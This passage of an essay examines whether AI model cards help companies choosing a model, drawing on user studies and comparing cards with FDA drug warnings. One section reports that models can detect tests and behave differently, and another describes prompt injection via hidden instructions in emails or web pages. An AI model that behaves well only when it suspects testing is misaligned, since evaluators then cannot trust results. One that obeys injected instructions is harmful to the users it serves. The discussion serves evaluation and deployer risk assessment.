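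Some makers have published very little for years. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. Earlier versions had some documentation, since Mamirov and colleagues reviewed xAI's account of how Grok 4.1 refuses requests and resists attacks. Still, a company that built on Grok before Grok 4.6 had less information about its model than one that built on Claude or GPT.

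About 300,000 of the 750,000 models on Hugging Face in July 2024 had no model card, but many uploads are experiments that nobody else will use. Chae and colleagues found cards for nearly all of the 500 most popular models in 2026, so missing cards are now a problem mainly for people who choose obscure models.

### Thirty thousand words

Deployers of the newest large models have the opposite problem: too much to read. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards and counted roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. OpenAI's document for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of recent cards. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read, and all 22 cards take about 32 hours.

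A company about to spend a million dollars on a model would want to compare several. Campsie and colleagues point out that makers often run different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings, so two long tables of results may have few numbers that a reader can fairly compare. On some older tests, all the leading models now score close to the maximum.

Most of the length also serves other readers. Anthropic's summary of the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with the risk that the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, speed up AI research, or cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of its own, and then turns to cyberattacks. Safety researchers and the public need all of this, but the insurance company doesn't need most of it.

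Some later results are useful to deployers. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. This matters to any firm whose assistant opens customers' emails. In a different set of agent tests, Opus 5.5 was the most willing of the models to help with legitimate security work, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Its lower refusal rate should concern a firm that lets outsiders give instructions to its coding agent. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so customers may see fewer failures than the results suggest.

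In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than those of Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. This comparison helps deployers choose between models. For example, a software company whose ordinary work somewhat resembles hacking could reasonably try Opus 5 first. Percentages would make the choice easier still.

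The order of topics had not changed much by November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the newest system card, goes through the card's chapters on catastrophic risk and cyberattacks before reaching those on harmful requests and on agents, where prompt injection comes up. Mowshowitz regularly analyzes system cards, sometimes at book length. Many deployers probably rely on summaries like these, and so depend on what a commentator found interesting.

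### When the model suspects a test

Longer model cards are less useful if their tests don't reflect how a model behaves in use. Models can sometimes detect tests and behave differently, and Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported this as a reason for less confidence in its own results.

A model can flag a prompt as a possible test and still respond as it would have otherwise. However, a good result then doesn't establish whether the model is safe generally or only when it detects signs of testing. Developers can disclose this uncertainty in the model card, but they can't easily quantify it.

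The doubt is serious for tests of whether a model will deceive its user or misuse a password, because a model that detects the purpose of the test can adjust its answers to look good. It matters much less for the gpt-oss score in Yoruba, because detecting a test doesn't make a model better at Yoruba.

Deployers' own tests may have the same flaw. If the furniture retailer's staff invent 300 customers with tidy problems and no spelling mistakes, the assistant may well detect that they are invented. Old conversations with real customers, with names and addresses removed, would be more convincing and closer to the assistant's actual work.

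### Why limitations stay vague

Hugging Face's study of its users, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that the sections on limitations and uses are the hardest parts of a model card to write. Without clear norms, which Tang and colleagues looked for in their interviews, a model's maker and someone who fine-tunes it can each leave a limitation for the other to document.

Writing a detailed model card doesn't take long. For an experiment on whether better cards increase downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote 42 cards of about 600 words, in an average of 40 minutes each. Testing how often a model misunderstands Argentine Spanish takes longer. A maker that hasn't run the test can only write that performance may vary between dialects, which is true but of almost no use to deployers.

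In a large company, knowledge of a model's weaknesses may be scattered across teams. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers who concentrate on performance, safety teams who assess risks and communications staff who decide what the public hears. A weakness that an engineer notices has to pass through all three groups to appear in a model card. The researchers offer this as an explanation and did not measure it, but it agrees with Winecoff and Bogen's finding that documentation is nobody's main job.

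*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) names the prospect of criticism or even liability as a major obstacle to disclosure inside companies. Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2019 proposal for model cards, is one of its five authors. A firm that publishes a bad figure exposes itself to criticism, while a competitor with a worse model and no figures looks fine. A vague warning avoids this risk and still lets the firm say later that it gave a warning.

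Model makers can reasonably reply that they can't list the failures of a general-purpose model because they can't list its uses. Meta makes this argument in its Llama cards. It could not have written a warning about refunds for sofas in Mexico City, for example. Several studies cited by Rao and colleagues support the argument, finding that even people with expertise in AI struggled to foresee how others would use a system and what could go wrong.

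The reply covers only part of what deployers want. Rao and colleagues separate risks that belong to a model from those that belong to a use. An image generator trained on pornographic pictures is more likely to produce them than one that wasn't, whatever it is used for. Its maker can disclose that in the model card without knowing who will use the model or how. Makers can also disclose that a model had little training text in a given language, or that it tends to invent sources. A bank or school that uses the model has to work out what harm such a fault would do there. Makers can also list the languages and dialects they tested, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, even though they can't test them all.

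Online platforms, charities and police use image classifiers to find pictures of child sexual abuse that no one has identified before. This task is about as narrow as the smile detector's, so the makers can't say they don't know what the software is for. Yet Rodriguez and colleagues report that, despite repeated requests, the makers had published no cards with results for these classifiers until November 2026. Something other than open-ended use must therefore explain why they hadn't published any.

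The exception is the card that OpenAI (2026) published on November 16 for one of its classifiers, which has separate sections on intended uses, known limitations and how to fit the classifier into a wider safety system. OpenAI tested the classifier on material from past cases, with help from the American non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and reported results by age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore two and a half to four times as high.

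That is a serious fault, but a platform can lower the score at which the software raises an alarm, or send more borderline pictures to human reviewers, and accept the extra false alarms. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap in actual use depends on how closely the test images resemble real ones. They also can't tell whether rival classifiers are better or worse, because the rivals publish nothing to compare. They credit OpenAI for revealing the gap and call on it to find the cause and show improvement.

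## Whether deployers read model cards and act on them

A limitation section helps only deployers who find the card, read the section, understand it and act differently as a result. If half of the deployers who reached each step completed it, only one in sixteen would complete all four. An insurance company that wants to sort complaints could fail at any of them. Its engineer might get the model inside a larger software package and never see the card, or might open the card only to copy the sample code. An engineer who does read the warning might not understand its statistics, or might use the model anyway because the project is late.

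Researchers have studied how people use model cards more than whether people find and read them. In most studies, they gave participants a card and asked them to look at it, so the results can't show whether the participants would have found or read it on their own.

### Finding the card

Hugging Face displays a model's card on the model's page, so visitors see at least the top of it. Models with cards accounted for about nine in ten downloads there in 2022. Cards may attract users, but popular models also tend to have makers with the time to write cards, which could explain the figure.

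In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether adding a detailed model card affects downloads. They picked 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, all with no card or one of at most 100 words, and gave each a detailed card. They published 26 of the cards in the week of November 7 and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

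Downloads also rise and fall for reasons that have nothing to do with cards. Liang and colleagues therefore drew 92 other models at random from those that met the same conditions, left their cards alone, and used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose downloads rise by 10% for the models with new cards and by 7% for the controls. The method assumes that the first group would also have risen by 7% without the cards, which leaves an effect of 3 percentage points. As an equation:

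Y = β₀ + β₁ · Treated + β₂ · After + β₃ · (Treated × After)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the experiment, so that very popular models don't dominate the results. "Treated" is 1 for models with new cards and 0 for controls, and "After" is 1 for the weeks after publication and 0 for those before. β₂ is the change among the controls (0.07 in the example), and β₃ is the effect of the cards (0.03).

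| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change among controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | Not statistically significant |

Downloads rose by an average of about 12% across all 42 models. The cards made a big difference in the smaller batch but no visible difference in the larger one.

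The small sample is probably the best explanation for the disagreement. With only 16 models, a few that became popular for some other reason could account for much of the 29%. Liang and colleagues mention the sample size, but they also suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download less over a holiday. Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls went through the same holiday, so the method should remove its influence.

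Even a reliable rise in downloads would be weak evidence about the effect of limitation sections. A detailed card usually also explains how to run the model, and that alone could attract people. More importantly, a good limitation section should turn some people away, and a count of downloads can't show whether it did. Suppose a model has 1,000 downloads a week, and a new card puts off 100 people for whom the model is unsuitable but attracts 390 others. Downloads rise by 29%. The rise would be the same if the card attracted 290 people and put off nobody. Even in the first batch, the cards might have put off as many people as they attracted. To find out, the researchers would have had to know what each person wanted the model for.

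### Reading it

The download experiment didn't record whether anybody read the new cards, and the other evidence on reading comes mostly from practitioners describing their own and their colleagues' habits. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, showed ten specialists in machine learning, language software and AI ethics a card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. All ten said the amount of text made the card hard to skim. One observed that some people read documentation from start to finish while others look at it only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many would read the whole card in advance on the job. Someone who opens the limitations section only after a problem may learn of a fault that customers have already encountered.

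This fits the skimming that Winecoff and Bogen report from studies inside companies. They add that user interface designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. A deployer using someone else's model usually can't, so it might read the card more carefully, or skip it and try the model out.

People can also miss errors in a card even when they read it for a purpose. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, gave 16 people a short, incomplete card together with the code it described. The card contradicted the code on the software libraries, the training settings and the description of the data. All 16 had built and shared a model before. Bhat and colleagues encouraged them to improve the card's accuracy but didn't tell them it contained errors.

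None of the 16 people corrected all three errors. Three corrected two and the other 13 corrected one, for a total of 19 corrections out of a possible 48. They had only about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, and some may have noticed errors they didn't fix. But they had access to the code, which deployers often don't.

### Understanding it

All ten specialists in Crisan and colleagues' study doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand the card or know how to act on it. Three said that terms such as accuracy, precision and recall can be hard even for students of the subject.

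The insurance company would need to understand these terms. Suppose it receives 100 urgent complaints in a week, and the model flags 80 messages as urgent, 60 of them correctly. The model's precision is 75% (60 of the 80 flagged messages), and its recall is 60% (60 of the 100 urgent complaints). A manager who took the 75% as a general measure of quality would not realise that 40 urgent complaints were waiting in the ordinary queue.

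Sometimes the problem is how the card is written. The card described the training data as "fairly neutral", and one specialist asked what that was supposed to mean. Another called such statements a "cop-out" because readers learn only that there is some bias somewhere. Adding statistics does not always help. One specialist thought, from results broken down by group, that the model did well for a particular group, but withdrew that judgement after noticing how few examples the score was based on.

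Crisan and colleagues used the interviews to design an interactive card. It had plainer text, definitions, and warnings about small groups, and it hid technical details until the reader asked for them. Readers could type in a sentence, see how the model classified it and say whether they agreed, or upload their own data. The insurance company could have pasted in 20 old complaints and seen within minutes whether the model classified them correctly.

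The researchers then tried the interactive card on 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information.

These results are encouraging, but the comparison favoured the interactive card. The analysts had already practised on the ordinary card when they saw the interactive one, and they were given a demonstration of it. The figures also measure how easy they found the card, and people can find a card easy and still misread it. Of the 20 analysts, 11 described their skills in machine learning or data science as advanced or expert, so deployers with less experience would probably struggle more.

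The analysts preferred the new card even without its interactive parts, so a maker that can't afford to build an interactive card can still improve its existing one by rewriting it in plain language and putting the important points at the top.

### What writers leave out

Readers can't learn from a model card about a limitation that its writer thought of but left out. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024), eight people played the developer of an imagined system that would help decide on either loans or university admissions. Each filled in a model card for the system and discussed it in an interview. Nunes and colleagues found signs that the participants had written down only some of the ethical issues they had considered.

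A bank reading the finished card couldn't tell whether the writer had considered an issue and dismissed it or had never thought of it. The participants were also reluctant to let the system decide entirely on its own, and tended to rely on someone outside the design team to mediate between it and the people it affected. If the bank assumes that the maker has dealt with such problems, nobody will deal with them. But the study had eight participants designing imaginary systems, so it can't show how often real makers leave things out.

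Reminding writers what a model card should contain might help. Bhat and colleagues mainly tested DocML, a tool that shows the standard headings of a model card beside the code as the writer works on the card. It also describes what belongs under each heading, links to good examples and flags empty sections before the writer exports the card. Of the 16 participants, eight used the tool, and three of those added a section on ethical considerations, in which they mentioned, for example, that the model used race and ethnicity. None of the eight who worked without the tool wrote about ethics.

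The difference could easily be luck. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics anyway, a random division into two groups of eight would put all three in the group with the tool one time in ten. Bhat and colleagues also point out that they had just told both groups about model cards, so a laboratory is a poor place to test whether reminders work. They would need to follow people who haven't just been told about model cards through months of ordinary work.

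### Changing the decision

A deployer who understands a warning still has to work out what to do about it. Winecoff and Bogen describe a 2021 laboratory study by Boyd of how practitioners use dataset documentation. Practitioners who had the documentation were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting, though those without it often recognised similar problems once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to form a concrete plan.

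The documentation therefore worked partly as a reminder, and a colleague asking "who could this harm?" might have had some of the same effect. Deployers differ slightly from Boyd's participants because they usually can't repair the training data but can often choose another model. A card that names a problem without suggesting a response may still leave them unsure what to do.

Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, software that drafts a risk report for a model by looking up the cards of similar models and accounts of past incidents. A language model turns this material into a list of risks and links each one to example uses and ways of reducing it. Risks that have already caused harm get higher priority.

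In their first study, 50 developers read the risk section of an ordinary card for one language model and a RiskRAG report for another. They imagined using the model to rank job applicants' assessments or filter CVs, and wrote an email asking their manager for approval. They then rated each document from 1 to 5. RiskRAG scored 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, against 3.40 for the ordinary section, and 4.08 against 3.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them. Overall, 74% of the developers preferred RiskRAG. Rao and colleagues had picked ordinary cards with relatively full risk sections, so empty sections do not explain the preference.

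The ratings for relevance to the task were much closer, at 4.27 and 4.04, and the difference was not statistically significant, which is a little surprising for a report organised around uses. The developers also had no easy way to check whether the risks were real. RiskRAG does make mistakes, and it listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that only describes images. A long list of plausible risks can look thorough even if some of them don't apply. Because the task was to ask for approval, the study couldn't show whether either document would have led anybody to reject a model.

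The second study came closer to a real choice. Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media workers to choose one model to describe a media organisation's photographs and one to subtitle broadcasts. For each task, participants read descriptions of two models and picked one. They then read about a past incident and the two models' risk reports, and could change their choice. Each participant read ordinary risk sections for one task and RiskRAG reports for the other, in random order.

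Of the 38 developers, 29 (76%) changed their choice after the ordinary risk sections and 31 (82%) after the RiskRAG reports. Among the designers, the figures were 62% and 70%, a difference of about three people. These differences are far too small to show that one kind of report leads more people to change their choice than the other.

Three quarters of the developers switched after reading an ordinary risk section, the kind of text that deployers supposedly ignore, but the incident they read about with it may have influenced them more. For the photograph task, participants read that a system had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas". For the subtitle task, they read that a system had invented violent language during pauses in speech. These accounts accompanied both kinds of report, and no group read only the incident or only the risk section. The 76% switching rate therefore reflects the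 combined effect of a disturbing incident, a risk section and an invitation to reconsider.

The choice of models also raised the figure. Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks, so neither was the right answer and switching was not an improvement. People who had no preference and chose at random each time would switch in half of the cases without reading anything, so the sensible baseline may be nearer 50% than zero. A company whose first choice was cheaper and more accurate would have stronger reasons to stay with it.

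A more informative test would pair a model that has a documented fault relevant to the task with one that doesn't. Researchers could then count how many people avoid the faulty model after reading an ordinary card, a better card or no card. They would also learn how many people a card deters from choosing the suitable model.

Confidence fell after the reading, significantly among the developers and the media professionals. Rao and colleagues write that it fell further with RiskRAG and take this as a sign of more careful thought, but the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant in any of the three groups. The time people took to decide did not change significantly either. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because anyone who felt sure about a choice between two equally good models had been too sure.

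The written explanations are better evidence for RiskRAG. Three of the paper's authors scored them on the number of risks, the number of ways to reduce those risks and the quality of the argument. Developers and designers did significantly better overall after reading RiskRAG's reports, but the improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance. Some participants may have just copied RiskRAG's suggestions. Copying would be fine for a deployer if the suggestions were right, since Boyd's participants got stuck because they lacked a plan.

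Some of the explanations also describe decisions that the 76% and 82% leave out. One developer proposed training the teams who would work with the model. A media professional wanted thorough testing for bias in different settings. Similarly, the insurance company might respond to a warning about second-language speakers by keeping the model and sending those customers' emails to a clerk. That could protect customers better than switching to a model with a vaguer card, but if only changed choices were counted, the warning would appear to have had no effect.

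Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants made these decisions once, in an artificial setting. The participants had no budget to keep to and no manager who had already promised the product to a client.

### Price, performance and the deployer's own tests

A company choosing a model divides its attention between the card, the price, benchmark scores and its own trials. The problems people report after adopting a model give some idea of what they care about. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) went through problem reports from 31 open-source software projects that use existing models and found 840 relevant ones, describing 915 separate problems.

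| Kind of problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Using the model, such as giving it input in the right format | 178 |
| Performance and quality of output | 172 |
| Conflicts with other software | 118 |
| Guidance and documentation | 115 |
| Memory and other hardware | 115 |
| Missing or faulty model files and settings | 111 |
| Requests for new functions or models | 106 |

About one problem in eight concerned documentation, and more than half of those (61 of 115) were how-to questions. Another 26 were about general documentation that was missing, incomplete or wrong. The people who wrote the reports mostly wanted to get the software working. The researchers divided the seven kinds of problem into 32 narrower ones, none of them specifically about bias or unsuitable uses.

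A card could help them with that. Memory alone caused 49 of the problems, and a maker can state how much memory its model needs. Meta gives a similar practical warning, that Muse Glimmer returns a blank answer when it runs out of space. Poor output, such as blank images or badly formatted text, accounted for 106 problems, more than any other narrow category. A good limitations section might have covered some of these too, but the study didn't check the models' cards.

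These records leave out the cases in which a card worked best, because somebody who reads a warning and picks a different model has no problem to report. They also leave out many people harmed by a model. An applicant who loses a job interview because of a biased filter, for example, is unlikely to file a report with the programmers. The list of projects dates from July 2023, and many of the complaints concern software for making or editing images, so companies that use language models may have a different mix of problems.

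Five of the 915 problems were requests to replace one model with another, usually to save computing resources, but also for reasons including cost, performance and newer versions. One developer wanted to replace the language model BERT with a lighter alternative because BERT slowed the software down. Five requests are too few to generalise from, but people can discover all of these reasons from a bill or a trial run without reading a model card. When developers considered requests for new functions, they sometimes weighed the risk of misuse, along with accuracy and cost.

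Developers who build on language models also rely heavily on their own tests. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the download experiment, interviewed 16 developers, watched eight at work and surveyed 50. They studied what developers need to know when they change a prompt, the written instructions that a program sends to a model. Many of the needs concerned results: which examples the prompt handled badly, whether a change had made anything worse, and which version worked best.

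Developers trying to fix unwanted output asked much less often which model or settings to use. Only 28% of those who rated this question said it came up often or always. They had already chosen a model by then, so a warning on its card would have come late. Neither this team nor Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed a company while it was choosing a model, so their results can't show how much a card influences that choice compared with price and benchmark scores.

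A deployer that would never reject a model because of its card might still use the card to decide what to test. Of the developers who rated the questions, 80% often or always asked which examples they should test, and 90% asked whether their examples were representative. A maker that names the dialects its model handles badly partly answers these questions for the insurance company, which then knows to include complaints written in those dialects in its trial. Nabla, similarly, read OpenAI's warning about healthcare and ran its own tests anyway.

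## What drug warning labels achieve and how far the comparison holds

No study has yet followed companies while they chose a model, so the best evidence on whether professionals act on written warnings comes from medicine. A doctor, like a deployer, picks a product that somebody else made and tested, and other people bear most of the harm if the choice is bad. Doctors' choices also leave records, so researchers can count prescriptions before and after a regulator adds a warning to a drug.

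### How companies and the FDA write a drug label

The label of an American prescription drug is a long document for doctors and pharmacists, and the sticker on the bottle includes only a small part of it. A company tests a new drug on patients, then sends the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a draft label. The FDA's reviewers check the draft against the trial results and negotiate changes. The company can't start selling the drug until the agency has approved the wording.

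Regulations fix the headings on a drug label. "Indications" are the uses that the company has supported with good evidence, and "contraindications" are the circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug. "Adverse reactions" covers side effects seen in trials or reported later. The most serious risks go at the top in a boxed warning, a few bulleted lines inside a black border. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, the FDA introduced the box in 1979. The agency can require a warning without proving that the drug causes the harm, as long as it has plausible information linking the two.

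Labels are incomplete when a drug goes on sale. *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012) explains that trials are often small and short, and their patients are too alike to represent everyone who will take the drug. About one in ten marketed drugs later needs regulatory action over a serious new problem. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected harms, and the FDA can then order a new label.

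The FDA revises drug labels to remove warnings as well as to add them. In January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from the labels of three GLP-1 drugs, a class that includes the weight-loss injection Wegovy. A review of 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims had found no added risk (epocrates, *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels*, 2026). In November the FDA (2026) required label changes across the class because of a possible link to a rare but serious eye condition.

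| | US prescription drug label | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Trials on patients, which the FDA reviews before sale | Whatever tests the maker chose to run |
| Wording | The company proposes it and the FDA approves it | The maker decides alone |
| Headings | Regulations fix them | Makers adapt or drop them |
| Uses | Each indication has evidence for that use | The maker names a few broad uses, often without a test of any of them |
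| Gravest risks | In a box at the top | Anywhere in the document, or nowhere |
| Revision | The FDA can order it | The maker can leave an outdated card in place, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's |
| Reader | A doctor or pharmacist | Anyone from a machine learning engineer to a shop owner |
| Who can refuse the product | The doctor, the pharmacist, the hospital or the insurer | Usually only the deployer |

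Drug labels and model cards are most alike in how they list uses. Neither a label's indications nor a card's "intended use" entry bans other uses, and American doctors may prescribe a drug for something its label doesn't list, which they call off-label use. But a drug company may not promote off-label uses, while a model card doesn't stop its maker from advertising unlisted ones.

### What doctors do after a warning

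*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviewed 49 studies of what happened after FDA warnings about 16 classes of drug. The response depended on what the FDA had asked for. When it advised doctors not to prescribe two drugs together, such prescribing fell gradually, and in most cases the decline was significant after more than a year or repeated warnings. When it advised against a drug for one group of patients, prescriptions fell for that group and for others too. The effects of general calls for caution varied widely. When the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely or order more laboratory tests, the review found no large or lasting effect, and repeating the advice added little.

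The finding on monitoring is discouraging for model cards. The main advice in Meta's Llama cards is that deployers should test the model for their own application, and OpenAI gave similar advice with GPT-2. This resembles asking a doctor to order regular blood tests, because both require ongoing work and nobody notices right away if it isn't done.

Piening and colleagues reviewed 50 articles, some of which Dusetzina also covered, and found that the warnings' apparent effect depended heavily on how researchers measured it. The simplest method compares prescriptions before and after the warning. Suppose monthly prescriptions fall steadily from 1,000 to 900 in the year before a warning and from 900 to 800 in the year after. The average drops by more than 10%, from 950 to 850, but the warning had no effect, because prescriptions were already falling at that rate. An interrupted time series avoids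 this mistake by extending the earlier trend and measuring the departure from it.

Eighteen of 25 before-and-after analyses (72%) found the effect the regulator wanted, but only 11 of 27 interrupted time series (41%) did. Another 11 of the time series found it on only some measures. Piening and colleagues add that none of the articles could rule out other influences, such as newspaper coverage of the same risk. The download experiment on Hugging Face had a control group, so it was better in this respect than most research on drug warnings.

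To avoid this problem, *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed published British data with a single time-series method. For each communication, it estimated how far prescriptions of the drug had moved from their earlier trend after 12 months.

| Kind of communication | Average change in prescribing (95% confidence interval) |
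|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the drug from sale | −78% (−60% to −96%) |
| Restriction or change of its approved uses | −34% (−12% to −55%) |
| Notice to "be aware" of a risk, with no recommended action | −11% (−8% to −15%) |
| Any of these, by letter to each health professional | −47% (−27% to −68%) |
| Any of these, in a drug bulletin | −13% (−6% to −20%) |

Regulators may save letters for the worst risks, which would exaggerate the difference in the last two rows. But the difference remains when Weatherburn and colleagues look only at restrictions, with falls of 42% after letters and 17% after bulletins. A model card is more like a bulletin, since the deployer has to look for it. Emailing everyone who had downloaded the model would be closer to a letter.

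These averages are probably too high for an ordinary warning. Of the 40 studies that Weatherburn and colleagues found, 26 concerned just four types of medicine, including antidepressants and the contraceptive pill, which had been in the news. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) started with the warnings instead in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*. They screened 128 warnings from several countries and kept the 24 that met their criteria. They then compared prescriptions with those in a country that had issued no such warning or, if there was none, with those from an earlier period. When four warnings about doses were excluded, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%).

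A fall of 6% may be the right response to a risk that affects few patients, but doctors' own accounts suggest that many of them never took in the warning. Dusetzina found doctors and patients largely unaware of specific recommendations. *How do safety warnings on medicines affect prescribing?* reports interviews in which doctors had limited awareness of the warnings and did not always believe them. Doctors are trained readers who choose drugs as part of their work, so a furniture retailer choosing its first model is unlikely to be better at absorbing the warnings in a model card.

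Prescriptions are also only an indirect measure of health. Goedecke (2018) examined 153 studies of regulators' actions and found that 27% looked at health outcomes. In the few British cases with usable data, Weatherburn and colleagues estimated that the outcomes regulators wanted to prevent fell by 10%, while unintended bad outcomes rose by 7%.

### Antidepressants and young people

The boxed warning on antidepressants is the most disputed case. In October 2003 the FDA warned that the drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. The agency required a boxed warning in January 2005 and extended it to adults up to age 24 in May 2007, according to The Hospitalist.

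The original boxed warning on antidepressants included figures from 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, and nobody died by suicide. The drugs therefore doubled the risk, but that meant two more affected patients in every hundred. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients closely, especially in the first months, but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

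Many doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants after the FDA's warnings. Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, studied the records of 11 American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below its earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below among young adults. It was also 14.5% below among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the study used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change.

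*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), a later and harsher review, concludes that the warnings may now do more harm than good. It found 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Several showed that young people received less mental health care after the warnings, and marked increases in poisonings and suicides followed. Only one study had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no increase. Soumerai and colleagues urge caution about that result because it comes from a single study, as HMP Global Learning Network notes. An article in *Regulation* (2026), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further than the review and argues that the FDA's decision appears to have increased youth suicide.

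The order of events fits that argument but doesn't prove it. Poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, since some are accidents and many attempts involve other methods. Newspapers and television also covered the risk heavily, so nobody can separate the effect of the box from that of the coverage. Results from elsewhere also conflict. Piening and colleagues reviewed three articles on suicide rates, and one of them, on British restrictions for under-18s, found no rise in suicides or in hospital admissions for self-harm.

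In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Pies and Dawson (2026) conclude that antidepressants protect adults overall and don't increase completed suicides among younger people. If that is right, frightening patients away from the drugs does harm. But that conclusion doesn't establish how many patients the boxed warning frightened away, or what happened to them.

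Regulators have drawn different lessons from this. In 2007 the FDA kept the boxed warning but added that depression is itself associated with a higher risk of suicide, a move that Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* called unusual. In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new boxed warning for patient leaflets and a card in or on the packet. Its chief safety officer said the aim was "not to discourage use", and the FDA's 2005 warning was not meant to discourage use either.

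A model card could cause similar harm on a smaller scale. Suppose a health charity reads that a model is weaker in Yoruba than in English and drops its plan for a Yoruba service. The warning helped if the charity uses a better model or a human translator instead. But if it offers no service at all, Yoruba speakers may be worse off than they would have been with a flawed one.

### Antipsychotics and people with dementia

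The 2005 warning on antipsychotics came closer to what the FDA intended. These drugs treat schizophrenia, but doctors also gave them to people with dementia to calm agitation and aggression, a use the FDA had not approved. The agency pooled 17 trials of the newer antipsychotics in such patients, most lasting about ten weeks. About 4.5% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 2.6% on a placebo, which is roughly one extra death for every 50 people treated. The FDA announced a boxed warning in April 2005.

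Dorsey and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of FDA Black Box Advisory on Antipsychotic Medication Use*, used a national survey of doctors outside hospitals to measure the response to the warning. Before the warning, use of the newer antipsychotics had been growing by 34% a year overall and by 16% a year among people with dementia. In the year after it, use fell by 2% overall and by 19% among people with dementia. Use among people with dementia was therefore about 30% lower than it would have been if the earlier growth had continued.

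The boxed warning may not explain all of the decline in antipsychotic use. Kales and colleagues (2011), in *Trends in Antipsychotic Use in Dementia 1999-2007*, found that total use among American veterans with dementia had begun to fall before any of the warnings, and fell faster after the boxed warning. Many patients kept taking the drugs. Until 2008, when the FDA extended the boxed warning to older antipsychotics such as haloperidol, doctors could avoid it by switching patients to one of those drugs, which were no safer.

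British regulators warned twice about prescribing antipsychotics to people with dementia. In 2004 they advised against using risperidone and olanzapine for behavioural symptoms because of the risk of stroke, and in 2009 they warned about antipsychotics in general. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compared the effects in Scotland and found much stronger evidence that the 2004 warning reduced prescribing than that the 2009 warning did. The study links this to differences in how the regulators designed and delivered the warnings, and notes that American research also found that warnings had more effect when they made clear what doctors should do.

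For many people with dementia, a doctor could reasonably try changes to their care instead of prescribing an antipsychotic. Going without an antidepressant could do more harm to a depressed teenager, whose illness went untreated if they did not receive therapy either.

### What the effective warnings had in common

Dusetzina concludes that doctors are more likely to respond when a warning is specific, when the regulator repeats it, and when they have another treatment to offer. The evidence for specific wording is mixed, however. Weatherburn and colleagues found that restrictions had about three times the effect of "be aware" notices, but Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between warnings with and without explicit prescribing advice. The two teams divided warnings differently. A restriction changes a drug's approved use, whereas Morrow and colleagues counted a warning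 as explicit even if it only recommended considering the risk when prescribing, which a doctor can do without changing anything. A model card that advises deployers to "consider the risk of bias before deployment" gives the same kind of advice.
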